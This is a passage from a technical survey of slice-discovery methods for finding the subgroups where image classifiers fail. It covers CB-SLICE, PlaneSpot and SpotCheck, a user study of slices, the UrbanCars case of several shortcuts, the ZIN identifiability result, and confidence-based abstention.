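where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, $\hat y$ is the original label prediction, and $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are the predictions after setting the concept to absent or present. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ measures how much the prediction changes. CB-SLICE averages the scores over each class's errors and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

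In the experiments, the final step receives only a yes or no for each concept, so setting a concept to its current value changes nothing. The score is then the effect of flipping the concept, multiplied by the probability the model gives to the flipped value. Suppose a model gives a waterbird in a forest a 20% chance of being a waterbird, and removing "forest" would raise this to 70%. The effect, measured as a divergence, is 0.58. If the model gives "forest" a probability of 60%, the score is 0.23, but at 99% the score is only 0.006. The selection therefore favours concepts that the model predicts with low confidence, and could overlook a shortcut that the model detects with high confidence.

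CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified examples by fitting a Gaussian mixture to their raw scores on the selected concepts. Two extra terms in the objective reward slices whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. This step therefore needs true concept labels for the validation errors too.

To explain each slice, CB-SLICE changes each concept again, this time measuring how much an example's slice membership changes. It uses the concepts with the largest effect as the slice's keywords and marks each as present or absent and as correctly or wrongly predicted.

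The marks distinguish two kinds of failure. Konforti and colleagues trained a model to add two handwritten digits, and coloured 90% of the (1, 1) pairs red. On the (1, 1) pairs that were not red, the model recognised both digits but gave the wrong sum, because it had rarely seen that combination of concepts. In another slice, it misread a 3 on the right as a 2. More examples of the rare combination might fix the first failure, but the second needs more varied images of 3s.

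### The five-seed comparison

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with earlier methods on four datasets, averaging over five random seeds. In each cell below, the first number is precision-at-10 and the second is the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the true group. "Sequential" models learn the concepts before the label, while "joint" models learn both together.

| Dataset | Model | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
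|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.25 | not applicable |
| Waterbirds | Sequential | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| Waterbirds | Joint | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.60 / 0.58 | not applicable |
| CelebA | Sequential | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| CelebA | Joint | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
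| MetaShift | Ordinary | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.34 | not applicable |
| MetaShift | Sequential | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MetaShift | Joint | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| Digit sums | Ordinary | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.55 | not applicable |
| Digit sums | Sequential | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Digit sums | Joint | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

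CB-SLICE has the best whole-slice precision in every row where it applies. Its lead in precision-at-10 is sometimes small or absent. On the sequential Waterbirds model it leads Domino by 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between seeds, and on the sequential MetaShift model it scores 0.82, just below GEORGE's 0.83. HiBug2's scores do not vary between seeds, which suggests the researchers reran the slicing on the same trained networks. If so, the standard deviations do not include the variation between networks.

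Comparing Domino's 0.53 with CB-SLICE's 0.83 on Waterbirds would also mix results from two different models. The ordinary network correctly classifies 75.0% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 47.7% for the sequential concept model and 63.6% for the joint one. A developer who trains a concept model to debug an ordinary network may therefore study failures that the ordinary network doesn't have.

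The larger problem is that CB-SLICE searches only the errors, while Domino divides up the whole validation set. The next table uses the published accuracies to show how much searching only the errors helps. Its error counts are approximate because it applies those accuracies to the joint Waterbirds model.

| Group | Validation images | Accuracy | Errors | Share of its class's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
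| Landbirds on land | 2,722 | 99.7% | 8 | 21% |
| Landbirds on water | 155 | 80.6% | 30 | 79% |
| Waterbirds on land | 44 | 63.6% | 16 | 28% |
| Waterbirds on water | 775 | 94.7% | 41 | 72% |

The two minority groups make up 5% of the validation set but 48% of the errors. Sorting the errors by class alone, as a confusion matrix does, gives an average precision of about 53% for the two groups, more than twice Domino's whole-slice precision of 24%. The rise from 53% to 76% is therefore the fairer measure of what CB-SLICE's concepts and clustering add on this model.

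Taking the best-matching slice for each group also raises precision-at-10. CB-SLICE divided these 95 or so errors into ten slices, and ten random slices of equal size would score about 0.45. The average slice has fewer than ten errors, so precision-at-10 is almost the same as whole-slice precision.

Domino divided Waterbirds into only four slices, which held 924 images on average. If a slice of that size contained every waterbird on land, they would make up only 5% of it, and every landbird on water would make up 17%. The small number of slices therefore partly explains Domino's low whole-slice precision. The proportions of each group in the data probably matter too, since Yenamandra and colleagues measured a precision-at-10 of 1.0 for Domino on the standard Waterbirds test set, where half of each class has the misleading background.

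CB-SLICE's high precision comes with low recall. The joint model misclassified about 46 of the 199 minority images, so all of CB-SLICE's slices together can contain at most 23% of the group. That may be enough to diagnose the problem, but not to list the group's members.

### Concepts that include the shortcut

The Waterbirds model learned 112 concepts describing the birds and four describing the background: bamboo forest, forest, lake and ocean. Annotators had therefore already labelled the shortcut, the background, on every image. The other datasets have the same problem because their concepts include hair colour on CelebA, indoors and outdoors on MetaShift, and the colour red in the digit task.

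With such labels, a developer can find the failing groups without a discovery method by computing accuracy for each of the 116 concepts in each of the two classes. Waterbirds in forests should be among the lowest of the 232 accuracies. HiBug2 could have made a similar comparison, since Konforti and colleagues gave it the true concept labels. But they had it search both classes together, because slices within a class were often too small for precision-at-10. In that search, a slice defined by "forest" consists mostly of landbirds, which the model classifies correctly. Within the waterbird class, the same slice would contain only waterbirds on land.

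CB-SLICE shows that a method can pick out the relevant concepts from a long list without anyone marking which ones are shortcuts. This is useful when a dataset already has detailed annotations, and the method can find combinations that nobody thought to check. But the comparison does not test whether the method can discover a shortcut that is missing from the list. Running it without the four background concepts would have tested this directly, but the paper's additional experiments vary other choices, such as the number of concepts and the type of network.

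One Waterbirds slice contains landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds, and CB-SLICE attributes the errors mainly to the wrongly predicted concept "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, so the mistake makes sense. But a model trained on these images could also have learned to predict "medium size" from the water. Without any background concepts, CB-SLICE might still group these birds correctly but lead the developer to collect pictures of landbirds of different sizes, when the model needed more pictures of landbirds on water.

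## How often the groups found are the true ones

Most evaluations so far measure whether a method recovers a group that researchers had already annotated or planted. A developer who runs a method on a new model also needs to know how many of the groups the method returns are real failures, and how many failures it missed.

### Why real data cannot settle it

Counting false alarms requires a complete list of the groups on which a model fails, and nobody has such a list for a model trained on real photographs. Suppose the annotated group is car interiors and a method returns vintage trucks. This may be a false alarm, or vintage trucks may be a real failure group that nobody has annotated. Finding every such group would require measuring accuracy on every subset of the data that a person could describe. Even the 20 attributes in the HiBug2 example above gave tens of thousands of combinations.

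The error rate of a returned slice also doesn't show whether the method has found a true group. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people. If a method returns only the misclassified 10%, every image in the slice shows zebras with people, and the model's accuracy on the slice is 0%. A developer would conclude that the model always fails on such images, when it is usually right.

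### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues generated the images themselves so that they would have a list of the true groups. In their benchmark, SpotCheck, each image has a plain or speckled background and a few simple shapes, and the model must detect whether a square is present. Six to eight features vary from image to image, such as the colour of the square or the presence of text. A failure group is a combination of five to seven features, for example a speckled background, a striped orange square and some text.

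The researchers built 100 configurations, each with its own dataset and a model with one to three failure groups. To plant a failure group, they gave all its training images the wrong label but kept the test labels correct. The trained networks had close to zero accuracy on the planted groups and about 99% on everything else, so they could have had few other failures that the researchers didn't know about.

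Knowing every group makes it possible to count both misses and false alarms. A returned slice $\hat S$ belongs to a true group $S$ if

$$\frac{|\hat S \cap S|}{|\hat S|} \ge 0.8$$

which means that at least 80% of its images come from that group. A method covers a group if the slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the group. Combining slices in this way is reasonable because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. The two scores are then

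$$\text{discovery rate} = \frac{\text{true groups covered}}{\text{all true groups}} \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = \frac{\text{slices that belong to no true group}}{\text{slices returned}}$$

For example, suppose a model has two failure groups, A and B, with 100 images each, and a method returns three slices. The top-ranked slice has 150 images, 90 of them from B. The next has 50 images, 45 of them from A, and the last has 45 images, 40 of them from A. The top slice contains 90% of B, but its precision is only 60%, so it belongs to neither group. The other two slices together contain 85% of A. The method has found one of the two groups, so its discovery rate is one half. One of its three slices belongs to no group, so its false discovery rate is one third.

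These thresholds are strict compared with the results in earlier sections. JTT's error set on Waterbirds, with a precision of 19%, would count as a false discovery. But the false discovery rate is also lenient, because Plumb and colleagues counted slices only down to the last one needed to reach a method's discovery rate, and left out configurations where the method covered no group. A developer who reads every slice could find many more false alarms.

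### PlaneSpot and the scores

Plumb and colleagues also proposed their own method, PlaneSpot, which clusters a two-dimensional map of the network's features:

1. Take the images of one class and compute their penultimate-layer features.
2. Reduce the features to two dimensions with scvis, an algorithm that biologists use to tell cell types apart, and scale both dimensions to run from 0 to 1.
3. Add the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, multiplied by a small weight $w$.
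4. Fit a Gaussian mixture, choosing the number of clusters with a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra clusters.
5. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

The ranking favours clusters that have both many errors and a high error rate. A cluster with 40 errors among 50 images scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, while one with 60 errors among 300 images scores 0.2 × 60 = 12.

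The researchers compared PlaneSpot with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow. Barlow uses a decision tree to divide the features of a separate network trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. Each method could return up to ten slices. The last column gives results from a later test on photographs.

| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, photographs |
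|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

On the synthetic images, PlaneSpot found most of the groups and raised few false alarms. InfEmbed later found slightly more of the groups, but with more false alarms.

When a model had more groups, every method found a smaller share of them, and the false discovery rate rose. Earlier evaluations, including Domino's own, mostly used models with one planted group, so Plumb and colleagues think those results may be too optimistic. All the methods except Spotlight also did worse on groups with longer definitions. Each extra feature in a definition roughly halves the group's size, so these groups are also rarer. Every method did worse on groups that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. The kind of feature that defined a group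 mattered less for PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the model's own representation, than for Domino and Barlow, which use another network's.

The methods often missed a group because they merged it with another. In the groups that PlaneSpot missed, 57% of the images were in slices that mixed several true groups, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's maps for the ten configurations where this was worst. In eight of them, a person could easily tell the groups apart, so the features were good enough and the error came from the clustering step. This suggests that showing the map to a person might work better than clustering it automatically.

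The scores also depend heavily on tuning. Plumb and colleagues used the true groups in 20 further configurations to choose one main setting for each method. In these tests, Spotlight's discovery rate was 88% when a region had to contain at least 1% or 2% of the data, but 49% at 0.5% and 48% at 4%. Domino's was 72% with its usual weight of 10 and 48% with a weight of 5. PlaneSpot's fell from 95% to 57% when it didn't use the model's confidence. A developer without group annotations can't tune a method this way, and one setting may not suit every group. Spotlight's 1% and 2% settings had the same average score but performed very differently on groups with short and long definitions.

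SpotCheck is also an easy test in one respect. If a model is wrong on nearly every image in its planted group and right on 99% of the rest, a list of its errors is nearly a list of the group. If a single group makes up 6% of the images, the list of errors would have about 86% precision and nearly 100% recall, enough to count as a discovery. The published comparison does not include this baseline. With two or three groups, the list would mix them together, so the test mostly measures how well a method separates one group of errors from another.

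The planted failures also come from wrong training labels rather than shortcuts, and Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that such failures may differ from those that arise naturally. They had also tried flipping only some of the labels in the intended groups, but just 5 of 50 models learned all of their planted failures when 30% were flipped and 36 did at 50%, compared with every model at 100%.

### The check on photographs

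To test whether the results held for real images, Plumb and colleagues planted failures in models trained on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects. The models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. A failure group was one type of object, such as zebras, or a combination, such as elephants with people. The researchers again mislabeled the training images in each group, but real photographs are less controllable, and only 65 of 90 models learned all the intended failures. They kept these 65 and lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

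Even with the lower thresholds, PlaneSpot found fewer than half of the planted groups, and Spotlight fell from 79% to 14%. Domino did much better than Spotlight on photographs, partly because it uses CLIP, which learned from similar images. Domino also beat PlaneSpot when a model had a single group made up of one type of object. The number of groups and their specificity had the same effects as on the synthetic images.

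The researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate here, because a model trained on photographs probably has failures that nobody planted.

### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is useful for diagnosis only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who had some experience with machine learning. The researchers trained an object detector on MS-COCO without planting any failures, then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on images of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

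The study used 40 slices from the two algorithms and 20 baseline slices, which were random samples of images where the model had missed the object. Each slice had 20 images, with the model's mistakes marked. Each participant saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, the participant wrote a hypothesis about where the model fails, selected the images that matched it and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

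Johnson and colleagues then checked the hypotheses. To check one, such as "broccoli on pizza", they used CLIP to find candidate images in the test set and confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of the whole class. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the hypotheses.

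| Slices from | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

With both Domino and PlaneSpot, more images fitted the person's hypothesis than with random errors, and the difference was statistically significant. Only Domino led to a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses than random errors did. People who saw only random errors were still right about a third of the time. PlaneSpot's slices were easier to describe than random errors, but about half of the hypotheses based on them were wrong.

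A hypothesis could fit a slice well and still be wrong. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about slices from the two algorithms. As in the zebra example, the algorithms search for errors, so they can return the worst images of a group on which the model does reasonably well. Many evaluations judge slices by whether their images have something in common, but this result suggests that coherence is a poor guide to whether a person will find a real failure.

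Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed: all three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only a quarter of the slices, and three different ones for 30%. They all agreed on "broccoli on pizza" for one PlaneSpot slice, but gave three different explanations for another. A team might benefit from comparing explanations, but a developer working alone would have no reason to suspect that others would interpret a slice differently.

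The percentages are approximate because they depend on how the test images were found. In a small trial with five hypotheses, the model's accuracy on matching images was 47% with one CLIP search and 30% with another, a difference almost as large as the 20-point threshold. Domino got the most correct hypotheses in every version of the check that Johnson and colleagues tried, but it also uses CLIP to form its slices, so a check based on CLIP may favour it. The participants worked with everyday objects, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better or worse.

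These studies measure how well current methods work, and better methods could improve on them. Some problems would remain even then.

### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one shortcut, but real images often have several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, the dataset of city and country cars mentioned earlier, to study what happens when there are two. The background and a second object beside the car each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000 training images reported in the paper's supplement. The two labels are equally common, so UrbanCars doesn't have the label imbalance that explained much of JTT's error set on Waterbirds.

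The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model loses when one or both clues are misleading, compared with its average on data with the training proportions.

| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| EIIL, first model trained for one epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
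| EIIL, first model trained for two epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Group DRO, told the background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, told the object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, told both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Except for group DRO with annotations for both shortcuts, every method in the table that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other. JTT did the same. This happens even with perfect annotations for one shortcut, so mistakes in the inferred groups are not the cause.

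The dataset's construction may explain this, because the second object still matches the label in 95% of the images with a misleading background. Giving these images more weight makes the background a less reliable clue but leaves the second object as reliable as before. The model can therefore lower its loss by relying on the second object instead of the background, without learning much more about cars.

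Error-based methods are also harder to use because a network learns the shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, the ordinary model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. No single stopping point gave errors that clearly marked both minorities.

A developer who had found only the background problem would think that group DRO had worked, because the loss from a misleading background fell from 15.3 points to 4.2. The developer would have to test on misleading objects to see that the loss from those had more than doubled. Partial fixes still helped the worst-affected images. When both the background and the object were misleading, the loss fell from 69.2 points to 56.5.

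Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where the shortcuts were watermarks, textures and backgrounds, but many of the increases were small. For example, retraining the last layer with JTT raised the loss caused by an added watermark from 25.4 to 26.4 points. It is hard to predict how serious the problem will be for a new model. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce transformers' reliance on several shortcuts, says the effects of interactions between shortcuts are still unknown. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) says the field lacks a theory of when fixing one shortcut strengthens another.

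Li and colleagues' own fix, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each type of edited image, such as one with a swapped background, and combines their predictions. It reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But someone has to name the shortcuts in advance to create the edited images, so the method can't replace discovery. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that tests of such fixes mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, though it may have switched to an unknown one.

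### Why the data may not determine the groups

In the coloured-digit experiment with XRM, the same training data had two different right answers, depending on whether shape or colour defined the label. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method that uses only inputs and labels has this problem.

They assume that some features, $X_v$, directly cause the label and that their relationship with it is the same in every environment:

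$$Y = g(X_v, \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise independent of $X_v$. The other features, $X_s$, are shortcuts, whose relationship with the label may change from one environment to another. The input is a one-to-one mixture of both kinds of feature. The learner receives data from several environments in a single pool, with no record of which example came from where.

According to the theorem, for any such process there is another that generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels, but in which at least one of the original shortcuts is a cause of the label. Because the two processes share the whole distribution, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

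Their example has two features, which one can think of as a digit's shape and colour. Each feature either matches or contradicts the label. The table below turns the probabilities into counts for 10,000 images, half from each environment.

| Source | Both match the label | Only shape matches | Only colour matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape defines the label, environment 1 | 3,000 | 750 | 1,000 | 250 |
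| Shape defines the label, environment 2 | 3,375 | 375 | 1,125 | 125 |
| Colour defines the label, environment 1 | 3,400 | 600 | 850 | 150 |
| Colour defines the label, environment 2 | 2,975 | 525 | 1,275 | 225 |
| Pooled data in either case | 6,375 | 1,125 | 2,125 | 375 |

When shape defines the label, shape matches the label in 75% of the images in both environments, while colour matches it in 80% of one and 90% of the other. When colour defines the label, colour matches it in 85% of the images in both environments, while shape matches it in 80% of one and 70% of the other. The defining feature is easy to identify when the environments are kept separate, because its match rate is the same in both, but the two cases become identical when the environments are pooled.

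The choice of shortcut determines which images count as the minority. If colour is the shortcut, the minority is the 1,500 images where colour contradicts the label. If shape is the shortcut, it is the 2,500 images where shape contradicts the label. Only 375 images belong to both sets. A method that returned exactly the 1,500 images would be perfect in the first case, but in the second it would have a precision of 25% and a recall of 15%, the same as a random sample of that size, because colour contradicts the label in those images only through noise.

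Lin and colleagues tested several methods on coloured digits with roughly these proportions. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns stable features but, unlike EIIL, requires the environments as input.

| Method | Told the environments | Test accuracy, shape defines the label | Test accuracy, colour defines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
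| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Only the defining feature | Not applicable | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Every method that was not given the environments failed badly in at least one of the two cases, while IRM did well in both. Chen, Bian and colleagues similarly concluded that artificially created environments are not enough for graph data, such as networks of linked items, without further assumptions.

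Despite the theorem, a developer can still find where a model makes mistakes. In the example, anyone with the labels can list the 1,500 images that a model relying on colour gets wrong. But they can't tell from the data whether the model should have relied on shape, which would make those images a minority that retraining could help, or whether the errors are unavoidable.

JTT, Learning from Failure and EIIL can still succeed because they also assume that the first model relies mostly on the shortcut. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* points out that such assumptions are difficult to check, since a shortcut could be almost any feature that doesn't directly cause the label. The assumption seems to hold on Waterbirds and CelebA, but good results there don't show that it will hold on a new dataset.

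### What outside information can add

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, replaces this assumption with extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. ZIN uses this information to look for groups between which the relationship between the model's features and the label differs as much as possible. It then learns features whose relationship to the label stays the same however the data is divided by this information.

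They proved that this works in their setting if some technical assumptions hold and the extra information meets two conditions. It must add nothing to what we know about the label once we know the true features. It must also vary enough that, for every shortcut, some division of the data changes the shortcut's relationship with the label.

Groups inferred from the inputs and labels alone can violate the requirement that the information add nothing about the label. If we divide the data by the label itself, every example in each part has the same label, so a classifier fitted to one part can ignore the features. Even the true features would then appear unstable, because the best classifier differs between the parts. Lin and colleagues show that EIIL has the same flaw because it is free to assign every example separately.

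In one simulation, the strength of the shortcut changed over time and the true feature matched the label in 90% of examples. Given the time of each example, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, almost the same as IRM with the true environments (85.5%). Ordinary training reached 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

On CelebA, the task was to detect smiling, with gender as the shortcut. ZIN didn't receive the gender annotation but could use others, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one of these annotations, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Ordinary training also reached 47.6%, while IRM, which received the gender annotation, reached 75.0%. So annotations that don't record the shortcut can help, but it may take several of them.

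ZIN's advantage over methods without extra information is not always large. Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data and tested on Africa, which was missing from the training data. ZIN reached 66.1% using each example's location, and EIIL reached 64.8% without it. With climate data instead of location, ZIN reached only 62.5%. Climate helps predict what grows in a place, so it breaks the rule against extra information about the label.

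### A shortcut without exceptions

All these methods need some examples where the shortcut and the label disagree. Without the 240 Waterbirds training images with misleading backgrounds, a model could classify every remaining image correctly from the background alone. JTT's error set could not contain any minority images, whatever the stopping point. If the validation data also lacked such images, a slice discovery method would have no errors caused by the background to find.

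Outside information doesn't help either when the background always matches the label. Such a background predicts the label perfectly in every possible division of the data, so it looks at least as stable as the bird. Lin and colleagues proved that when a shortcut's relationship with the label never changes, their method favors including the shortcut, because it improves predictions without any penalty.

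Missing examples don't always lead to failure. When Plumb and colleagues left all images of the intended failure groups out of training, none of 50 models learned the intended failures. But the square still defined the label in that experiment, and the researchers had not provided an easier clue that always agreed with it. A developer can find out whether a model depends on such a clue only by testing it on images where the clue is wrong.

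Li and colleagues did this for a shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and maps of the pixels that influenced a standard network's predictions highlighted the watermark. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, the network's accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%.

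The original validation images gave only slight evidence of this. None of the cartons in them had a watermark, and the network recognised just 48% of these cartons, so a search for errors could have shown that it did poorly on cartons. But the drop in accuracy on other objects appeared only after the researchers made the watermarked images.

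## Compared with flagging low-confidence inputs

A developer who doesn't know where a model fails can accept its answers only when its confidence is high and pass every other input to a person. This is simpler than searching for hidden groups, needs no group annotations, and works on new, unlabelled inputs. If it caught the same errors as a discovery method, developers would have little reason to use discovered groups to decide which inputs a person should check.

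The confidence threshold is easy to set. As *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains, the developer chooses what share of inputs the model should answer, then sets the threshold at the matching percentile of confidence scores on held-out data. If the model should answer 90% of inputs, the threshold is the tenth percentile.

### Low confidence and error are different signals

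With two classes, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the true label. Its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. For a threshold $\tau$, the two rules are

$$\text{confidence flag: } \max(p,\,1-p) < \tau \qquad\qquad \text{error set: } p < \tfrac12$$

The table shows how they differ when the threshold is 0.9.

| Probability of the true label | Prediction | In the confidence flag | In the error set |
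|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Right and confident | No | No |
| Between 0.5 and 0.9 | Right but unsure | Yes | No |
| Between 0.1 and 0.5 | Wrong and unsure | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 or less | Wrong but confident | No | Yes |

An input for which the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the wrong class belongs in the last row. The confidence flag misses it because 0.98 is well above the threshold. The error set includes it because the true label has a probability of only 0.02, but calculating this requires knowing the true label. An error set can therefore help people learn about a model from labelled data, but it can't be used directly to decide which new inputs a person should check.

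Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, put both signals on one scale, the margin. For two classes it works out as

$$m = \tfrac12 \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The margin is positive for correct predictions and negative for errors, and its size is the model's confidence. The error set contains every input with a margin below zero, while the confidence flag selects inputs in a band around zero. The input above has a margin of −1.95. Raising the threshold widens the band in both directions, so it includes the most confident errors last.

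*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls low-confidence errors known unknowns and high-confidence errors unknown unknowns. In its example, the training data contain only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour separates the classes perfectly, so a model can learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It then classifies a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

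*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that small groups tend to get lower confidence because the model has little data on them, so a confidence threshold sends a disproportionate share of their examples to a person. A shortcut can instead raise the model's confidence, because it makes a minority example look like a typical member of the other class.

### What a threshold does to the worst group

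Jones and colleagues trained ordinary models on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and a set of chest X-rays called CheXpert-device. The X-ray task is to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, and the shortcut is a support device such as a chest tube. The researchers raised the confidence threshold step by step and measured accuracy on the inputs each model still answered.

As the threshold rose, average accuracy increased on all five datasets, but the worst group often did not benefit. Its accuracy fell on CelebA. On Waterbirds, CivilComments and the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others, mostly by small amounts. On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of all inputs, while the second-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. The worst group's error rate was therefore about 1.5 times the second-worst group's when the model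 answered every input, and five times as high when it answered half.

A group's accuracy at a threshold $t$ on the margin scale is

$$A(t) = \frac{P(m \ge t)}{P(m \ge t) + P(m \le -t)}$$

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes bell curves, raising the threshold increases accuracy that starts at 50% or more and decreases accuracy that starts lower. The next table shows three hypothetical groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

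| Group's average margin | Accuracy without a threshold | Accuracy with a threshold of 0.88 | Accuracy with a threshold of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 77% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 23% |

In the last group, most of the very confident predictions are wrong, so a stricter threshold mainly removes correct answers. The worst group on CelebA also started with accuracy below 50% in these experiments. On Waterbirds and the X-rays, the worst group started above 50%, but its margins were skewed towards confident errors, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

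A threshold can also raise the worst group's accuracy and still be unfair to it. To test this, Jones and colleagues compared each threshold with an imaginary rule that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but spreads them at random, regardless of group. The confidence threshold did substantially worse than this rule on the worst group. They proved that if every group starts above 50%, a threshold can match the random rule throughout only if

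$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{e_{\text{others}}}{e_{\text{worst}}}$$

where $f(0)$ is the density of a group's margins at zero and $e$ is its error rate. If the worst group has an error rate of 30% and the others have 3%, its density at zero must be at least ten times theirs. In other words, the model must be unsure about the worst group far more often, and a shortcut tends to prevent that.

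Measuring confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off, gave similar results. Training with group DRO helped more. Accuracy on the worst group then rose consistently as the threshold rose, although small gaps to the random rule remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Jones and colleagues did not try group DRO with discovered groups. If discovered groups work as well here as they do for improving worst-group accuracy, a discovery method could make confidence a more useful flag.

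Jones and colleagues left open whether it is fair for a model to answer some groups more often than others. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) examines this question for vision-language models used without further training. It measures the share of each group's inputs that a model leaves unanswered under a single threshold.

Two other recent tests show how many errors confidence can miss, although neither involves shortcut groups. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) studied a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The failure rate was 64% for the least confident quarter of image pairs and 6% for the most confident quarter, so confidence was informative overall. Within each quarter, though, it distinguished failures from successes little better than chance. On the more confident half, where 12.2% of pairs still failed, confidence had an AUC of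 69.9%, compared with 90.0% for a separate probe that predicts failure.

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) studied language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. It measured uncertainty by how much five sampled answers to the same question differed. In its two main settings, 42% and 59% of the wrong answers had no disagreement among the samples, so a flag based on this signal can catch at most 58% and 41% of the errors, whatever the threshold.

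### Errors and disagreement as selectors

The tests so far measure how a threshold affects known groups. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested which signal best picks out the minority. They compared four ways of choosing a small set of held-out examples for adjusting a network's last layer.

Two of the selectors need true labels because they pick the examples with the highest loss. One uses the loss of the fully trained model, and the other uses the loss of a model stopped early. The other two selectors need no labels and pick the examples on which two sets of predictions differ most. One compares the trained model's predictions with and without dropout, and the other compares the trained model with its early-stopped version. The table shows what share of each selected set came from the worst groups, which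 on Waterbirds are the two groups with misleading backgrounds.

| Dataset | Share in the held-out data | Trained model's errors | Early model's errors | Disagreement under dropout | Disagreement with the early model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 45% | 45% | 55% | 67% |
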